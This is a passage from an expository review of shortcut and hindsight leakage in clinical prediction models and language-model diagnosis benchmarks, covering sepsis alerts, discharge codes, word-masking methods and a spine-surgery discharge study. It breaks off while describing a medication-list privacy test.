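Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues asked in a 2021 paper whether models that predict patients' risks combine what clinicians have recorded to find something clinicians have not, or only repeat what clinicians already think. The paper's title describes these two possibilities as standing on clinicians' shoulders and looking over them. Kamran and colleagues say their time-cut test follows the kind of evaluation that paper proposed.

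If two patients have the same temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results, but a doctor has ordered a blood culture for only one of them, a model that gives that patient a higher score has learned from the doctor's suspicion. This can be sensible, because the doctor may have noticed mottled skin or confusion that is missing from the model's data. The higher score gives that doctor no new information, but it could help someone who has not seen the patient, such as a pharmacist deciding which prescription to prepare first.

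A developer can investigate the question by training one model only on clinicians' actions, another only on measurements of the patient, and a third on both. If the third is hardly more accurate than the first, the measurements add little to what the clinicians' behavior already reveals. Kamran and colleagues' comparison model, which used no orders, provides a partial version of this experiment. Before patients met the criteria, it reached an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.62 for Epic's model, so access to the orders brought little benefit even then.

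### Deaths predicted from discharge codes

Diagnosis codes also record clinicians' conclusions. To show how much these late entries reveal, Ramadan and colleagues trained models to predict in-hospital deaths using only the codes from the same stay, without vital signs, laboratory results or drugs. The data covered 422,534 MIMIC-IV admissions, 2 percent of which ended in death.

The simplest model, a logistic regression, reached an AUROC of 0.976. Two more complex models did about as well. All three outperformed published models that used many more kinds of data from the same hospital.

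The most influential codes show why. In the logistic regression, a code for brain death multiplied the predicted odds of dying by 113, cardiac arrest by 220 and palliative care by 98. In the other two models, a do-not-resuscitate order was among the top two predictors. Brain death leaks the answer because it is nearly the outcome itself. Palliative care and do-not-resuscitate orders leak it because they often follow a clinician's judgment that the patient may die, so they resemble treatment cues. Nakayama and colleagues mention a plainer example, a model that predicted death from a hospital chaplain's blessing.

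Some cues are harder to recognize. The code for a superficial injury to the cornea ranked 17th in importance in one of the models. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians document such minor problems when a patient is otherwise stable, which would make the code a sign of survival. A reviewer who looked only for codes related to death would miss it.

The study does not measure how much of the 0.976 is due to leakage, because the researchers did not train a second model without the late codes. Some codes, such as those for diabetes or a broken leg, describe conditions that clinicians knew about on the first day, so the amount of leakage may vary widely among the 37 of 92 same-stay studies that used diagnosis codes. These studies are relatively well cited, because Ramadan and colleagues selected those with the most citations per year.

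They recommend relying on storage times because documentation lags behind events, so other timestamps can be misleading. Coders mark whether a condition was present on admission only after they have assigned the codes, so the mark does not show which codes are safe to use. Codes from earlier stays are safer, provided that nobody has since changed them in a billing dispute, and so are lists of current problems with a time for each entry. MIMIC has neither those lists nor times for its codes. Ramadan and colleagues also want every paper to state when each type of input became available.

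Checking storage times removes inputs that the model would not have in practice, but some of the remaining predictions can still come too late to help. In the invented sepsis example, the system stored the antibiotic order at 10:30, so a prediction at 11:00 can legitimately use it, even though the resulting alarm comes after the doctor's decision. A developer also needs the time-cut test to exclude such predictions.

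### Admission predicted from drugs in the emergency department

Clinicians' orders can also be the right input. *A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations* (Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2017) describes work with a New York hospital that wanted to know early which emergency patients would need a bed. Preparing a bed took about two hours, during which the patient occupied a place in the emergency department. The hospital wanted to predict the doctors' decision, so there was no harm in learning from what they had already ordered. Drug orders were the earliest useful record because doctors usually placed them before lengthy tests and a settled diagnosis.

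The first dataset listed which of 398 drugs each of 5,980 patients had received. The best model, a small neural network, reached an AUROC of 0.80. To explain a prediction, the researchers removed drugs from the patient's list, starting with the one whose removal changed the score most, until the predicted outcome flipped. They used the removed drugs as the explanation. Unlike deleting one word at a time, this method can find two drugs that substitute for each other in the prediction. The researchers then grouped patients with the same explanation and counted how many the hospital had admitted.

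| Drug that explained the prediction | Patients | Admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Furosemide, for heart failure | 44 | 82% |
| Vancomycin, an antibiotic | 185 | 74% |
| Sodium chloride, an intravenous fluid | 313 | 32% |
| Diatrizoate meglumine, a contrast agent for scans | 103 | 30% |
| Ibuprofen | 231 | 6% |

Overall, 28 percent of patients were admitted, so the fluid and the contrast agent were weak predictors of admission. Doctors order a contrast agent to find out whether something is wrong, and a reader cannot tell from the order what the scan showed.

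Krause and colleagues therefore added the final diagnoses, using a new dataset of 154,580 patients. The AUROC rose from 0.68 with drugs alone to 0.88. Diagnoses replaced drugs in almost all the explanations, and only a few strong cues such as vancomycin and ibuprofen kept some influence. Sepsis as the explanation meant admission in 114 of 115 patients.

The researchers concluded that the diagnoses leaked the admission decision. Doctors decided whether to admit a patient at about the time they made the final diagnosis, so the more accurate model, which used diagnoses, would have produced its prediction too late to save much time. The researchers judged the less accurate model, which used only drugs, to be more useful. Here the drugs came before the diagnosis, whereas in discharge summaries a drug is usually the late information that gives the diagnosis away.

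The improvement from 0.68 to 0.88 overstates what the diagnoses added. About half of the patients in the new dataset had no recorded drugs, possibly because of a data collection error. Without those patients, the model based on drugs reached 0.80 again. The dataset also contained an administrative shortcut. Under an earlier policy, doctors could leave out the diagnosis when they admitted a patient, so "Unspecified" became a sign of admission.

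Krause and colleagues recorded whether a patient had received a drug, but not when. Some patients may have received vancomycin while already waiting for a bed. Restricting the model to data recorded before the admission decision would show how much of the 0.80 came from information available early enough to be useful.

### Risks in use

The most direct risk is that the alarm comes too late, and this may happen even when it precedes the formal onset of sepsis. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read case histories based on eight real patients and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. In Dutta and colleagues' evaluation, the new Epic model gave a median warning of 3.4 hours at a balanced threshold.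 Clinicians reading a prepared case may suspect sepsis sooner than a busy ward team would, so the gap in practice is probably smaller.

A late alert can still speed up care if it prompts someone to act on an existing suspicion. MetroHealth, a Cleveland hospital system, reported that emergency patients received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of the hospital when their providers had access to Epic's sepsis alerts. Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which the first version of Epic's model did not shorten the time to antibiotics. The benefit may depend on who receives the alert and what they do with it.

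If a model relies on orders, untreated patients get low scores partly because no clinician has ordered anything for them. A nurse or doctor who is reassured by a low score may then wait longer to act, which keeps the score low. Clinicians might reasonably expect an alarm to catch this kind of oversight. False alarms also do harm, since they can lead to unnecessary antibiotics and draw staff away from patients the model has missed.

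Published scores can hide a model's reliance on what clinicians have already done, because the same model can look strong or useless depending on which predictions an evaluation includes. A hospital choosing a model should therefore ask how well it performs on predictions made before clinicians acted, how onset was defined, and how many patients were excluded.

Clinical notes will make these checks harder. Dutta and colleagues expect future sepsis models to use language models to extract information from notes, such as a clinician's suspicion of infection. A sentence like "concerned about sepsis, will send cultures" is a very strong cue, but it repeats the clinician's conclusion. It may also enter the record before the first order, so if the time cutoff is based only on orders, a prediction that used this sentence would count as an early success. For a model that reads notes, the cutoff has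 to be the first written suspicion or the first order, whichever is earlier.

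## Diagnosis benchmarks written after the fact: what remains when names and treatments are deleted

Tests of whether language models can diagnose patients usually rely on old records. In a typical benchmark, a model reads a short patient description, orders examinations, receives the results and names a disease. The builders take the description from a discharge summary and often have another language model rewrite it. The clinician who wrote the summary knew the diagnosis, so the description may contain hints that no doctor had when the patient arrived.

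Benchmark builders mostly try to keep the diagnosis from leaking into case descriptions by removing the name of the disease. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) found that this isn't enough, because descriptions written after the fact made diagnosis much easier with or without the name. Deleting treatment words also made almost no difference, but a classifier that depends heavily on drug names could still produce that result.

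### The same patient in four versions

Zhu and colleagues selected 27,489 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV, one per patient, covering 50 common groups of diagnoses such as heart failure and intestinal obstruction. They excluded transfers and patients whose diagnosis seemed to be known before admission. They then compared four descriptions of the same patient:

- **Complaint:** the patient's sex and chief complaint, often only a few words.
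- **Reconstruction:** what staff recorded at triage (the complaint, vital signs, pain score and urgency), plus the sections of the discharge summary on allergies, past illnesses and family history.
- **Benchmark-style summary:** an account of the patient's state before arrival, which a language model wrote from the hospital record. Its instructions, copied from an existing benchmark called DiagGym, told it to leave out tests, treatments and the hospital course.
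- **Discharge history:** everything in the discharge summary before the physical examination.

The instructions for the summaries did not work reliably. A filter rejected 34.6 percent of the summaries because they stated the diagnosis, and 46.9 percent of those that passed still contained a diagnosis word.

Four language models (three sizes of Qwen2.5 and Microsoft's Phi-4) read one description at a time and ranked the 50 groups. They had no training on the task. Random guessing would have been right 2 percent of the time. The main comparison covers the 1,053 test patients who had both a triage record and a summary that passed the filter. The table shows how often the top-ranked group was correct, averaged over the four models. The last column gives results for a simple text classifier trained on other patients' descriptions of the same type.

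| Description | Language models | Same, diagnosis names deleted | Same, second group of patients | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 25.2% | 20.1% | 23.5% | 35.0% |
| Reconstruction | 25.4% | 21.4% | 25.0% | 33.1% |
| Benchmark-style summary | 39.7% | 36.1% | 36.2% | 48.1% |
| Discharge history | 45.3% | 41.7% | 43.1% | 55.1% |

Accuracy was 14.2 percentage points higher with the summary than with the reconstruction, and 19.8 points higher with the discharge history. Fluent prose explains little of this, because accuracy rose by only 1.5 points when a language model rewrote the reconstruction in the summary's narrative style. The prompt mattered more. With a different prompt, tested on one model, the advantage shrank to 10.0 points for the summary and 7.1 for the discharge history.

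Deleting diagnosis names lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points for every description, including the complaint, which sometimes names a disease too. The models had therefore used the names to some extent. But the loss was similar for all descriptions, so the summary's advantage rose only from 14.2 to 14.8 points, and the discharge history's from 19.8 to 20.3.

### The registered replication

Zhu and colleagues originally set out to study whether simulated test results leak the diagnosis. When a model orders a test that the patient never had, many benchmarks use a simulator to invent the result, and that simulator often has access to the final diagnosis. The researchers wrote down a hypothesis, a measure and a decision rule before each run, and none of their five tests of simulators found a leak. They noticed the large effect of the case descriptions only afterwards, while exploring the data, so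 it may be a fluke.

They therefore registered a replication with the same models and prompt on 1,091 patients who were not in the first comparison. Each advantage had to be at least 5 points and statistically significant after correction for testing two advantages. The summary's advantage was 11.1 points (95 percent confidence interval 8.9 to 13.2), and the discharge history's was 18.1 points (15.8 to 20.3).

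This makes a fluke very unlikely. But the second group came from the same hospital, and the researchers constructed its descriptions the same way, so any peculiarity of MIMIC or of the reconstruction would affect both results. All the models were also fairly small and could run on the researchers' own server. Larger models might do better with every description, and the study cannot show whether the gap would shrink.

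### Deleting the treatment words

To find out which words carried the extra information, Zhu and colleagues used the simple text classifier, which counts words and word pairs and learns how strongly each one points to each group of diagnoses. They deleted one class of words at a time from both the training and test summaries, trained a new classifier on the remaining text, and measured its accuracy on 1,760 test patients.

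With complete summaries, the classifier was correct for 49.1 percent of patients. Deleting any one of five classes of words (diagnosis, treatment, work-up, hospital course or patient history) changed this by less than 1 percentage point. Deleting all five together raised accuracy to 49.9 percent, but the difference is only about 14 patients and may be chance. A classifier given only the chief complaint reached 35.8 percent.

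The words with the largest weights suggest where the remaining information was. These are some of them:

| Diagnosis group | Words with large weights |
|---|---|
| Gastrointestinal hemorrhage | melena, stools, black, bleeding |
| Intestinal obstruction | flatus, bowel, abdominal pain |
| Acute pulmonary embolism | pleuritic, dyspnea, clots, PE |
| Chronic kidney disease | ESRD, kidney, dialysis |
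| Biliary tract disease | RUQ, jaundice, ERCP |

Most of these terms are symptoms, synonyms or abbreviations. Melena is black, tarry stool caused by bleeding, and pleuritic pain gets worse when the patient breathes in. "PE" and "ESRD" (end-stage renal disease) are abbreviated diagnoses. "RUQ" is the right upper quadrant of the abdomen, where gallbladder pain is usually felt.

A classifier that relies on symptom words looks better than one that depends on prescriptions, because a doctor would reason from many of the same symptoms. But a symptom word can also reflect a clinician's suspicion. Patients with a bowel obstruction often cannot pass gas, but few would mention it unprompted, so "flatus" probably appears in a note because somebody already suspected an obstruction and asked. Similarly, "melena" is the clinician's word for what a patient reports as black stools.

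Two of the words in the table, "dialysis" and "ERCP", refer to treatment or procedures. Dialysis replaces the work of the kidneys, and ERCP lets doctors examine the bile ducts and remove stones from them. Either word could describe care from before the admission, which would make it legitimate information on arrival. Still, the summaries contained treatment cues even though the language model had instructions to leave treatments out.

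Those instructions also weaken the deletion test, because if most treatments were already missing, deleting the rest could change little. The discharge histories would have been a harder test, since 42 to 47 percent of them list a procedure, but Zhu and colleagues deleted only diagnosis words from them, and did the same when testing the language models. The study therefore doesn't show how a language model performs on a treatment-rich history once the treatments are removed.

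### Two cues with the same information

A more basic limitation is that Zhu and colleagues trained a new classifier after each deletion. This method, called refitting, measures how much information the remaining text contains. Testing whether a given classifier uses certain words requires masking them without retraining it. The two methods can give completely different results when two cues carry the same information.

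In this invented example, 100 of 200 notes describe patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. The symptom "melena" and the drug "pantoprazole", which reduces stomach acid, are always mentioned together, in 90 of the notes about bleeding and 10 of the others. One classifier predicts bleeding whenever it finds "pantoprazole", a second whenever it finds "melena", and a third whenever it finds either word.

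| Share of notes labeled correctly (invented) | Uses only the drug | Uses only the symptom | Uses either word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete notes | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Drug deleted, classifier fixed | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Symptom deleted, classifier fixed | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Both deleted, classifier fixed | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Drug deleted, new classifier trained | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Both deleted, new classifier trained | 50% | 50% | 50% |

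Once the drug name is deleted, a newly trained classifier learns the symptom instead and does just as well. This happens whether the original classifier relied entirely on the drug name or ignored it, so retraining cannot be used to tell the two apart. The 50 percent in the table is the score of a classifier that labels nobody as bleeding.

When patients arrive with melena and have not yet been treated, the classifier that uses only the drug misses all of them, while the other two find them. The classifier that uses either word labels every patient who takes pantoprazole for heartburn and has no melena as bleeding. It passed both tests that deleted a single word, so those tests would have falsely reassured a developer. Adding the drug's name to a note about a patient without bleeding would reveal the problem.

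Zhu and colleagues' classifier probably spreads its weight across several words. They used logistic regression with a penalty on the squares of the weights. If two words always occur together, giving each a weight of 1 has the same effect on the prediction as giving one of them a weight of 2, but the penalty is 1² + 1² = 2 instead of 2² = 4. "Dialysis" and "ESRD" don't always occur together, but they overlap enough that the penalty favors using both. A large neural network has no such simple rule, and training may leave it relying on one cue and making little use of the other.

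Refitting is still useful to a developer deciding what to remove, because it shows whether a new classifier can be equally accurate on that data without treatment words. Zhu and colleagues' result supports the conclusion that it can, at least for summaries with few treatments.

### Why researchers retrain at all

If words are masked without retraining the model, it may fail because the text looks strange rather than because an important word is missing, as with LIME's altered copies. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed how large this effect can be in images. A network that recognized 76.7 percent of photographs correctly was right only 0.5 percent of the time after a random 90 percent of the pixels were replaced with a constant value. A new network trained on equally damaged photographs was right 63.5 percent of the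 time, so most of the useful information had survived.

One proposed test of an explanation method removes the inputs it ranks highest, then retrains the network to see how quickly accuracy falls. The retrained network is no longer the one under study. Accuracy also may not fall until every redundant input is gone, so the recommendation is to test several levels of removal. In clinical notes, complete removal is difficult because the same fact can appear as a symptom, an abbreviation, a drug and a laboratory value.

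Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted the method to text. They masked the words an importance measure ranked as important, retrained the model and repeated the process. If the measure is faithful, accuracy should fall faster than when random words are masked. They found that a measure's faithfulness depended on both the model and the task.

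*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) describes a later method that avoids retraining. It fine-tunes a model on partly masked text from the start, so that the gaps in the test resemble its training data. The test then hides the most important words in stages and recalculates importance after each stage, because a word may become important only after another word that carries the same information is hidden. A developer could train a diagnostic classifier this way, hide every treatment in the test notes, and compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from hiding the same number of random words. This would measure the classifier's reliance on treatments without the errors that unfamiliar gaps cause.

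Language models that diagnose without task-specific training don't need refitting, so researchers can remove the information and run them again. Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026) did this with 40 rare cases in *CLExEval*. Clinicians removed the name of the disease, then the strongest clue, then the two strongest, and finally made details such as the patient's age or the timing of symptoms more general. They kept the text grammatical throughout. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 95.0 to 32.5 percent.

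The model clearly depended on the information that the clinicians removed. But a good doctor would also do worse without the best clues, so the drop in performance is not evidence of a shortcut. The clinicians chose which clues to remove by their importance to the diagnosis and did not separate symptoms from treatments. To test whether the model relies on treatments, they would need two versions of each case, one without the treatments and one without equally informative symptoms.

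### When the placeholder becomes a cue

How researchers hide a word can also change the result. Zhu and colleagues deleted diagnosis terms in one version of the text and replaced each term with a placeholder in another, then trained a new classifier on each version.

| Accuracy of the text classifier | Complete text | Terms deleted | Terms replaced by a placeholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark-style summaries | 49.1% | 49.5% | 52.5% |
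| Discharge histories | 55.9% | 55.8% | 57.4% |

Replacing the names with placeholders made the diagnosis easier to predict than leaving them in. Zhu and colleagues think the number and position of the placeholders reveal how often and where the text named a disease, which differs among diagnoses. For example, people with asthma usually know they have it, so a history often names it, whereas doctors tend to discover a pulmonary embolism in the hospital. If 80 of 100 asthma notes and 20 of 100 embolism notes contained a placeholder, a classifier that checked only for a placeholder would get 160 of the 200 notes right.

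Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, had already described the same problem in images. If a method hides the pixels showing an object, a retrained network can learn from the position of the hole whether the object was on the left or the right. They express this with mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

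I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

For clinical notes, C is the diagnosis, x′ is the masked text and M is the pattern of hidden positions. The left side is the information the masked text gives about the diagnosis, which limits how accurate a retrained classifier can be. On the right, I(C; x′ | M) is the information the remaining words add once the pattern is known, and I(C; M) is the information the pattern gives alone. The subtracted term, I(C; M | x′), is the information the pattern would add once the masked text is known. A placeholder makes the pattern fully visible, so this term is zero and all the information in the pattern helps the classifier.

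Deleting terms makes the pattern harder to recover than replacing them with placeholders, although a broken phrase such as "history of and hypertension" can still reveal a gap. In Zhu and colleagues' data, using deletion instead of placeholders changed accuracy by less than half a point for the two language models they checked. The summary's advantage for the smallest Qwen2.5 model was 14.4 points with placeholders and 14.8 with deletion.

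Placeholders are riskier when a classifier trains on the masked text, because it can learn what they mean. If a developer replaces each drug name with the same marker before training, the classifier can still use how many drugs the patient takes and where the note mentions them. In the tests with planted words by Bastings and colleagues, LIME usually worked better with placeholders than with deletion, but the classifier was already trained and could not learn what a placeholder meant.

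Another measurement problem hid the benefit of the summaries in one of Zhu and colleagues' registered tests. They compared the average probability that two classifiers, one trained on summaries and the other on complaints, gave to the correct diagnosis. The averages were almost identical, at 0.192 and 0.190, because the classifier trained on summaries was less confident in its answers, even though it was right 13.4 percentage points more often. After the researchers adjusted both classifiers so that their confidence better matched their accuracy, the averages were 0.352 and 0.221. They still reported the registered test as failed, and they recommend comparing classifiers by accuracy or by a score that properly accounts for confidence.

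### How much of the advantage is hindsight

The 14.2 and 19.8 points are upper limits on the effect of hindsight. MIMIC-IV contains no emergency doctor's note from when the patient arrived, so the reconstruction has no account of how the illness began. A doctor who talked to the patient would have known more than the triage record shows.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with an invented patient. The triage record describes a 68-year-old woman with weakness, a fast pulse, low blood pressure and a history of hypertension and osteoarthritis. The summary of the same admission mentions two days of black, tarry stools and daily ibuprofen for knee pain. Together these suggest gastrointestinal bleeding, which ibuprofen can cause. The summary would read the same whether the patient reported these details within minutes of arriving or whoever wrote it picked them out because they already knew the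 diagnosis.

Unlike most drug cues, the ibuprofen here is a possible cause of the disease rather than a treatment for it, and the patient was taking it before anyone made a diagnosis. Deleting every drug name would remove a fact that a doctor would want. The reconstruction also omits the list of patients' home medicines, so part of the summary's advantage may come from drugs that staff could have known about at triage.

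Some of the discharge history's advantage is more likely to be real hindsight. The history includes procedures from the hospital stay, which the reconstruction leaves out, and it raised accuracy by 5.6 points more than the summary did. The summary's advantage was largest for diseases that doctors usually confirm with a scan or a procedure, at 48 points for intestinal obstruction and 34 for stroke caused by a blocked artery. It disappeared for nonspecific chest pain, headache and nausea, where the diagnosis is nearly the same as the complaint. Hindsight could explain this pattern, but so could the missing conversation with the patient, since a good description of the symptoms helps most when the complaint is vague. Each group had only 10 to 31 patients.

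Letting the models order examinations reduced the advantage but did not remove it. Six models that could request up to eight real results scored an average of 7.2 points higher with the summary than with the reconstruction, and 12.5 points higher with the discharge history. Only two models, adjacent in the ranking, switched places. A benchmark whose descriptions include hindsight may still show which of two models is better, but its scores overstate how well either would do with the information available at triage. Zhu and colleagues recommend building cases from information that staff recorded on arrival, or at least publishing a score for that version next to the usual one.

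Knowledge of the diagnosis can also shape the numbers in a case, and deleting words wouldn't remove it. In an exploratory analysis of 175 patients with diseases usually diagnosed by laboratory tests, one model was 4.0 points more accurate when the simulator that made up the test results had the full case file than when it had only the complaint. With the full file, the simulator changed 61 percent of the unexpectedly normal results into abnormal ones typical of the disease, compared with 39 percent without it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this may explain the higher accuracy, but the analysis doesn't separate the effect of the diagnosis from that of the rest of the file.

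Treatment cues may matter more for rare diseases. Zhu and colleagues cite an audit by Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Auditing evaluation artifacts and data leakage*, which showed that language models inferred rare diseases from treatments recorded in retrospective case descriptions. This is compatible with the small effect of treatment words in the emergency summaries. Many common emergencies are treated with the same fluids, antibiotics and painkillers, whereas some rare diseases have a drug that doctors prescribe for almost nothing else. Imiglucerase, for example, replaces an enzyme that people with Gaucher disease lack, so its name nearly identifies the diagnosis. The symptoms of such diseases are also less familiar and less specific, so a model has fewer other cues to use if the drug name is deleted.

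## Deleting cues before training: discharge after spine surgery and medication lists

Zhu and colleagues deleted words from case descriptions to measure how much information was left. Developers can also delete suspected cues from training notes so that a classifier never learns them. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints*, with models that predict whether a patient will go home the day after elective spine surgery. They removed cues such as "dc" and "tomorrow", which indicate a discharge rather than a diagnosis, though the same method could remove drug names. They present the resulting models as safer, but their tables give little support for this, partly because the main results before and after the deletion seem to come from different sets of cases.

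### How the method chooses words

The method has five steps:

1. Train a probe model on the notes with these words left in. It serves only to find cues, and nobody is meant to use its predictions. Cho and colleagues used BioClinicalBERT, a version of BERT trained on clinical text.
2. Compute SHAP scores, which estimate each word's contribution to a prediction, on the training notes only.
3. Select the words that are both in the top 1 percent by score and on a prepared list of discharge terms.
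4. Replace those words with a placeholder.
5. Train the final model on the masked notes.

The method deletes little because a word must meet both conditions. The scores can shorten the list but not add to it, so a cue that nobody listed stays in the notes, however high its score.

In an example from the same group's follow-up, *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026), the method removes "tomorrow" from "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled". The rest of the sentence still indicates that the patient will probably leave soon.

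Whether such a sentence is leakage is debatable. If a surgeon writes it on the day of the operation, it is available when the model makes its prediction. A hospital that wants to know how many beds will be free should use it, just as the New York emergency department could use doctors' drug orders. It would do little to help find patients who could go home but whose team has not yet planned their discharge. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that some of the masked words reflect legitimate planning.

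The way they selected notes may have created another cue. For patients who left the next day, they kept only notes from the day of surgery. For the others, they excluded notes from the day before discharge onward, which would leave several days of notes for a patient who stayed a week. A phrase such as "postoperative day 2", which would not be on a list of discharge terms, would then reveal that the patient had not gone home the next day. The follow-up describes the input as notes from the day of surgery only, so this may not have happened.

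### Using the method on drug names

To remove treatment cues, a developer would train a probe to predict diagnoses and use a list of drugs in step 3. If "amiodarone" scored high for atrial fibrillation, the program would mask it and train a new classifier.

The choice of which words to delete would have to depend on the diagnosis, since a blood thinner's name is a cue for atrial fibrillation but proper evidence for the code for long-term anticoagulant use. If one classifier assigns both codes from the same copy of the note, the developer cannot delete the name for one code and keep it for the other. The developer would have to use separate classifiers or accept the loss for one of the codes.

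Rare drugs could also be left in. Suppose 5 of 10,000 notes mention a drug, and it has a SHAP score of 0.8 in each of them. Its average score over all the notes is only 0.0004, so it might fall outside the top 1 percent even though it decides the prediction in those five.

One round of deletion may not be enough. After "amiodarone" is deleted, the new classifier may learn to rely on another heart-rhythm drug that the probe barely used. Cho and colleagues ran the procedure once, but a developer could repeat it, using each new classifier as the next probe, until no drug on the list has a high score.

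### Whether the masked models were safer

The main experiment combined the notes, converted into weighted word counts, with 627 other variables. Cho and colleagues tested four kinds of model on it. These are the results for LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees:

| LightGBM, validation set | Before SHAP-guided masking | After |
|---|---|---|
| Precision for next-day discharge | 0.67 | 0.00 |
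| Recall for next-day discharge | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| F1 for next-day discharge | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Precision is the share of predicted discharges that were correct, and recall is the share of actual discharges that the model found. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a discharge, 0 otherwise), so lower scores are better.

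After masking, LightGBM predicted no discharges. Two of the other models also predicted none, and logistic regression found only 9 percent of discharges. Cho and colleagues call this behavior conservative but concede that such a model has no practical use unless the hospital lowers the threshold for predicting a discharge. The AUROC of 0.91 suggests that a lower threshold could work, because the model still ranked most discharged patients above the others.

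The apparent improvement is in the Brier score, which depends heavily on how common discharges are. The published figures make it possible to calculate this. Before masking, LightGBM found 82 percent of the discharges and wrongly flagged 12 percent of the other patients. If p is the share of patients discharged the next day, then

precision = 0.82p ÷ [0.82p + 0.12(1 − p)] = 0.67,

which gives p ≈ 0.23. The paper's counts of correct and incorrect predictions confirm this, with 70 discharges among 313 patients, or 22 percent. (Those counts give a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.73, which differ from the table but produce the same F1.)

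After masking, the model predicted that every patient would stay. 96 percent of those predictions were correct, so only 4 percent of the cases must have been discharges.

Predicting the average probability p for every patient gives a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.174 when 22 percent are discharged and 0.038 when 4 percent are. LightGBM's score was about half of that both before masking (0.09 ÷ 0.174) and after it (0.02 ÷ 0.038). On this rough comparison, nearly all of the improvement in Brier score disappears.

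The masked score of 0.02 is impossible for the original 313 patients. A model that predicts no discharges at a threshold of 0.5 must have given each of the 70 discharged patients a probability of discharge below 0.5. Each of these patients adds at least 0.5² = 0.25 to the total squared error, so the Brier score cannot be lower than 70 × 0.25 ÷ 313 = 0.056.

The logistic regression results also suggest that the masked analysis used a different set of cases. Precision after masking was 0.69, which requires at least 9 correct predictions out of 13. If those 9 were 9 percent of all next-day discharges, there were about 100 such discharges. If these made up 4 percent of all cases, there were well over 2,000 cases, but the three parts of the dataset contain only 1,956 patients. The masked analysis may have counted each note separately. Patients who stay longer have more notes, which would reduce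 the share of cases that ended in a next-day discharge.

If the training data changed in the same way, the missing predictions may have little to do with the masked words, because a model trained on very few discharges will rarely assign discharge a probability above 0.5. The comparison is also weak because, according to the methods section, fixed rules had already removed "discharge", "dc" and many timing phrases from the notes in the main experiment. The SHAP-guided step could remove only what those rules had missed.

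### The comparison that used only notes

In a smaller but more informative comparison, Cho and colleagues trained BioClinicalBERT on the notes alone, before and after SHAP-guided masking, without the fixed rules. They also trained LightGBM on the other variables alone.

| Input | AUROC | Precision | Recall | F1 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes, unmasked | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
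| Notes, masked | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Other variables, no notes | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.04 |

Here the masked model still predicted discharges. For every 100 patients who went home the next day, the unmasked model found 68 and raised about 43 false alarms, while the masked model found 57 and raised about 29. The masked model thus raised about 14 fewer false alarms but missed 11 more discharges. Whether that is safer depends on how the hospital uses the predictions. Preparing for a discharge that doesn't happen wastes staff time and might pressure a team to send a patient home early, but a missed discharge may only delay the paperwork.

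Raising the threshold of the unmasked model would also produce fewer false alarms and more missed discharges. The lower Brier score is better evidence of a real improvement, because it does not depend on the threshold. But Cho and colleagues did not mask an equal number of random words for comparison, so they cannot rule out that any masking would have had this effect. They also note that the placeholders themselves may have become cues.

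In the follow-up, Cho and colleagues masked discharge terms such as "tomorrow" only in the training notes. This resembles real use, where the terms would still appear in the notes, but it does not show how accurate the model is without them. BioClinicalBERT had already encountered these words in its earlier training, and they may still have affected its predictions because they resemble words that remained in the training notes. Cho and colleagues report that SHAP scores for discharge terms fell sharply after masking and that descriptions of pain and physical function gained influence, but they give no figures. A direct test would delete the terms from the test notes and count how many predictions changed.

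The model without notes had the highest AUROC, above LightGBM's 0.92 with both kinds of input. Procedure codes and demographic details contributed most to its predictions. If that result holds up, the hospital could avoid the cues in the notes by leaving the notes out. But the Brier score of 0.04 is suspiciously low. With that precision and recall and 22 percent discharges, about 15 percent of the predictions were wrong, and those errors alone add at least 0.037 to the score. The remaining predictions would have to be almost perfectly certain, so this row may also come from a different set of cases.

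### Removing revealing drugs from medication lists

The list of cue words can differ between patients. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 choose which drugs to remove from each patient's medication list. They were studying privacy rather than shortcuts. They had trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model, on 378,035 family practice notes and wanted to know whether it would reveal a patient's sensitive diagnoses to someone who knew only a few facts about the patient.

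In one test, those facts were the patient's name, basic personal details and medication list. A list containing an HIV drug would have given the answer away, so the researchers removed such drugs first:

1. GPT-5 received the patient's notes, the current medication list, and a table of six diagnoses with their usual codes, drugs and symptoms. The diagnoses were depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder, HIV and abortion.
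2. For each diagnosis, it decided whether the patient had it.
3. If so, it copied out the drugs on the list that were mainly used to treat that diagnosis and gave a reason for each.
4. A program checked that the copied text really appeared in the source.

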